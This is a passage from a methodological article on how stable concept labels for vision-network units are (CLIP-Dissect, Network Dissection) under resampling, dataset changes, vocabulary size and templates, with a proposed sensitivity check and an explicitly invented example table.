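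With the limit at $t-1$, the guarantee is weaker than it looks because the runs are not independent. If they were, the best word would almost certainly win more than five runs even if half of all runs chose the wrong word. But every resample comes from the same probing images, so if those images happen to favour the wrong word, most of the resamples will too. The guarantee also assumes that the best word is on the list and beats every other word by a fixed margin. The set is therefore best read as a description of how much the label varies, and a stable label still has to be tested for correctness.

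Resampling takes little time because the program computes the activations and CLIP embeddings only once. For CLIP-Dissect on ConvNeXt with Broden's concepts, 100 resamples added about 30% to the running time. With 20,000 words, the resampling took longer than computing the activations, but the two together took just over ten minutes.

### When the images come from another collection

Resampling can't show whether a label would change with a different kind of image. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* by running Network Dissection twice on the same ResNet-18, a network trained to recognise places. One run used images and annotations from ADE20k, and the other used those from Pascal. Both collections are part of Broden.

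Ramaswamy and colleagues compared the labels of 123 neurons that had a strong match in both ADE20k and Pascal. Of these, 60 got very different labels according to the main text, and 69 according to the appendix, which lists every neuron. The flip rate was 49% or 56%, depending on how different two labels have to be to count as a flip. One neuron was called "pool table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal. Others changed only from "plant" to "potted plant", which Ramaswamy and colleagues did not count as very different.

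Such a change could happen if a neuron responds to both pool tables and horses and each collection brings out one of these roles. Ramaswamy and colleagues think this is rare, since only 7 of the 69 neurons passed Network Dissection's threshold for both concepts. But the check depends on the two collections using the same words, and ADE20k annotates buses as "autobus" and aircraft as "plane". For the 13 neurons whose Pascal label was "bus" or "airplane", that label scored zero on ADE20k regardless of what the neuron responds to, so more than 7 of the neurons may have two roles.

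The flip rate also combines two effects, because changing the collection changed both the images and the list of annotated concepts. A CLIP-based method could separate them by keeping the word list fixed while changing the images, and then doing the reverse.

The images in the two datasets do differ. Dogs appear in 12% of Pascal's images and 0.5% of ADE20k's, and Pascal's bedroom images tend to show a person or an animal on a bed, with little of the room visible. Ramaswamy and colleagues advise choosing probing images that resemble the network's training images.

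They also give a way to measure how closely the probing images resemble the training images. They retrained only the network's last layer, using the probing images, to reproduce the network's original predictions. The closer the resemblance, the better this should work. The retrained layer reproduced 75.7% of the predictions with ADE20k, 63.7% with Pascal, and 89.3% for a bird classifier probed with test images from its own dataset. The method needs no concept annotations, so it also works for the unlabelled images that CLIP-Dissect uses.

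### Is the vocabulary large enough?

A test from May 2026 addresses the question that the bound leaves out, though for a classifier's predictions and not for unit labels. Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, remove every concept on the list from an image's embedding and check whether the classifier changes its prediction. If $N$ is the number of images, the result is

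$$\alpha=\frac{\text{images whose prediction changes after removing all listed concepts}}{N}.$$

If the prediction usually stays the same, the classifier must be relying on something the list does not cover. The user chooses the value of $\alpha$.

Canizales and colleagues tested zero-shot CLIP on ten classes of animals and objects. When they selected the concepts with the strongest average similarity to the images, positive or negative, 150 concepts were enough to reach 0.75 with all three removal methods they tried. They needed 650 when they instead used the most frequent words in a collection of captions. A short list chosen for the images can therefore cover as much as a general list about four times as long.

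The result depends on how the concepts are removed. With the 50 strongest concepts, one method gave an $\alpha$ of 0.875 and the other two gave less than 0.5.

A long list can also pass the test because of its length alone, so the test is better at detecting that a list is too small than at confirming that a large one is adequate. One of the methods removes the part of the embedding that the listed words' vectors can express. CLIP's embeddings had 512 entries in this study, so any 512 words with linearly independent vectors would remove everything, regardless of what they mean. Running the test on an equally long list of random words would show how much of $\alpha$ comes from length.

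The nearest equivalent for units is to add candidates to the list and test whether the labels become more accurate, as Bouanani and colleagues did with their generated phrases. If they do, the original list was missing useful words.

### A proposed sensitivity check

The following proposal combines these methods. It labels the same units using every combination of several vocabularies, templates and encoders. For example, three vocabularies, four templates and two encoders make 24 runs. Testing every combination matters because a template may change labels with one vocabulary but not with another.

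*Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) sets a precedent by varying seven defensible choices in the analysis of circuits, the groups of units that together produce a particular behaviour in a network. It also points out that an analyst who can pick the alternatives after seeing the results can make an explanation look stable, which is a reason to choose them beforehand.

1. Choose the units at random, and keep the probing images and scoring rule fixed.
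2. List the vocabularies, templates and encoders that a careful user might have chosen, and leave out any that are clearly unsuitable, such as an origami template for photographs.
3. Allow "no label" as a result. Scores from different encoders and lists are not comparable, so a single threshold won't work. Instead, shuffle the unit's activations among the images, find the best-scoring word, and repeat this many times. Give the unit a label only if its real best score is higher than 95% of the shuffled ones.
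4. Merge synonyms, so that a change from "sofa" to "couch" does not count.
5. For each choice, report the flip rate when only that choice changes. For each unit, report the margin over the best word with a different meaning, and the agreement, which is the share of pairs of runs that give the same label.

Step 4 can change the result a great deal. *Necessary or Sufficient?* (2026) compares two ways for language models to explain their decisions: naming the reasons in their own words or picking them from a fixed list. Answers were more reproducible with the fixed list, because paraphrases no longer counted as changes. Candidates for neuron labels also come from a fixed list, but the list usually contains synonyms.

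A dictionary such as WordNet is more reliable for identifying synonyms than similarity in CLIP's embedding space, where even unrelated words lie close together. Broader and narrower terms, such as "bridge" and "arch bridge", should stay separate because they imply different things about what the unit detects.

The table shows invented results for five units, two lists and two templates with one encoder.

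| Unit | Short list, bare word | Short list, "a photo of a {}" | Long list, bare word | Long list, "a photo of a {}" | Agreement after merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "dog" | "dog" | "dog" | "dog" | 100% |
| 2 | "sofa" | "couch" | "couch" | "sofa" | 100% |
| 3 | "bridge" | "bridge" | "arch bridge" | "arch bridge" | 33% |
| 4 | "stripes" | "zebra" | "zebra" | "zebra" | 50% |
| 5 | no label | no label | no label | "balloon" | 50% |

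Each list allows five comparisons between the templates, one for each unit. The label changes in four of the ten comparisons, so the raw flip rate for templates is 40%. Merging "sofa" and "couch" lowers this rate to 20% and lowers the flip rate for the choice of list from 60% to 40%.

Unit 3's label depends only on the list, so the next step is to test the unit on other kinds of bridges. Three of the four runs label unit 4 "zebra", but all four use the same encoder and may reflect its associations, so the matching labels aren't evidence that "zebra" is correct. Testing the unit on pictures of striped shirts would help to settle it. Unit 5 should probably stay unlabelled, because "balloon" appears in only one combination.

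Averages alone would hide these differences. In van der Ben and colleagues' language-model experiments, the average simulation score for one model stayed between 0.57 and 0.71 across four collections of text. Yet the ten features that scored best on one collection of web text overlapped less with the ten best on another than random selections would have. A report should therefore include the results for each unit, especially if someone will use the labels to select particular units. It should also give the exact word lists, templates, encoder versions, scoring rule and probing images, so that others can repeat the runs.

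A margin of 0.01 can mean different things with different encoders, so the margin needs a scale. The share of bootstrap resamples in which the top label ranks first provides one, because it is comparable across settings. At the speed Yan and colleagues report for 20,000 words, 100 resamples for each of 24 runs would take a little over two hours on one graphics card. A random sample of 200 units is enough to tell whether the template changes a few labels or a large share of them, since the standard error at a flip rate of 20% is 2.8 percentage points.
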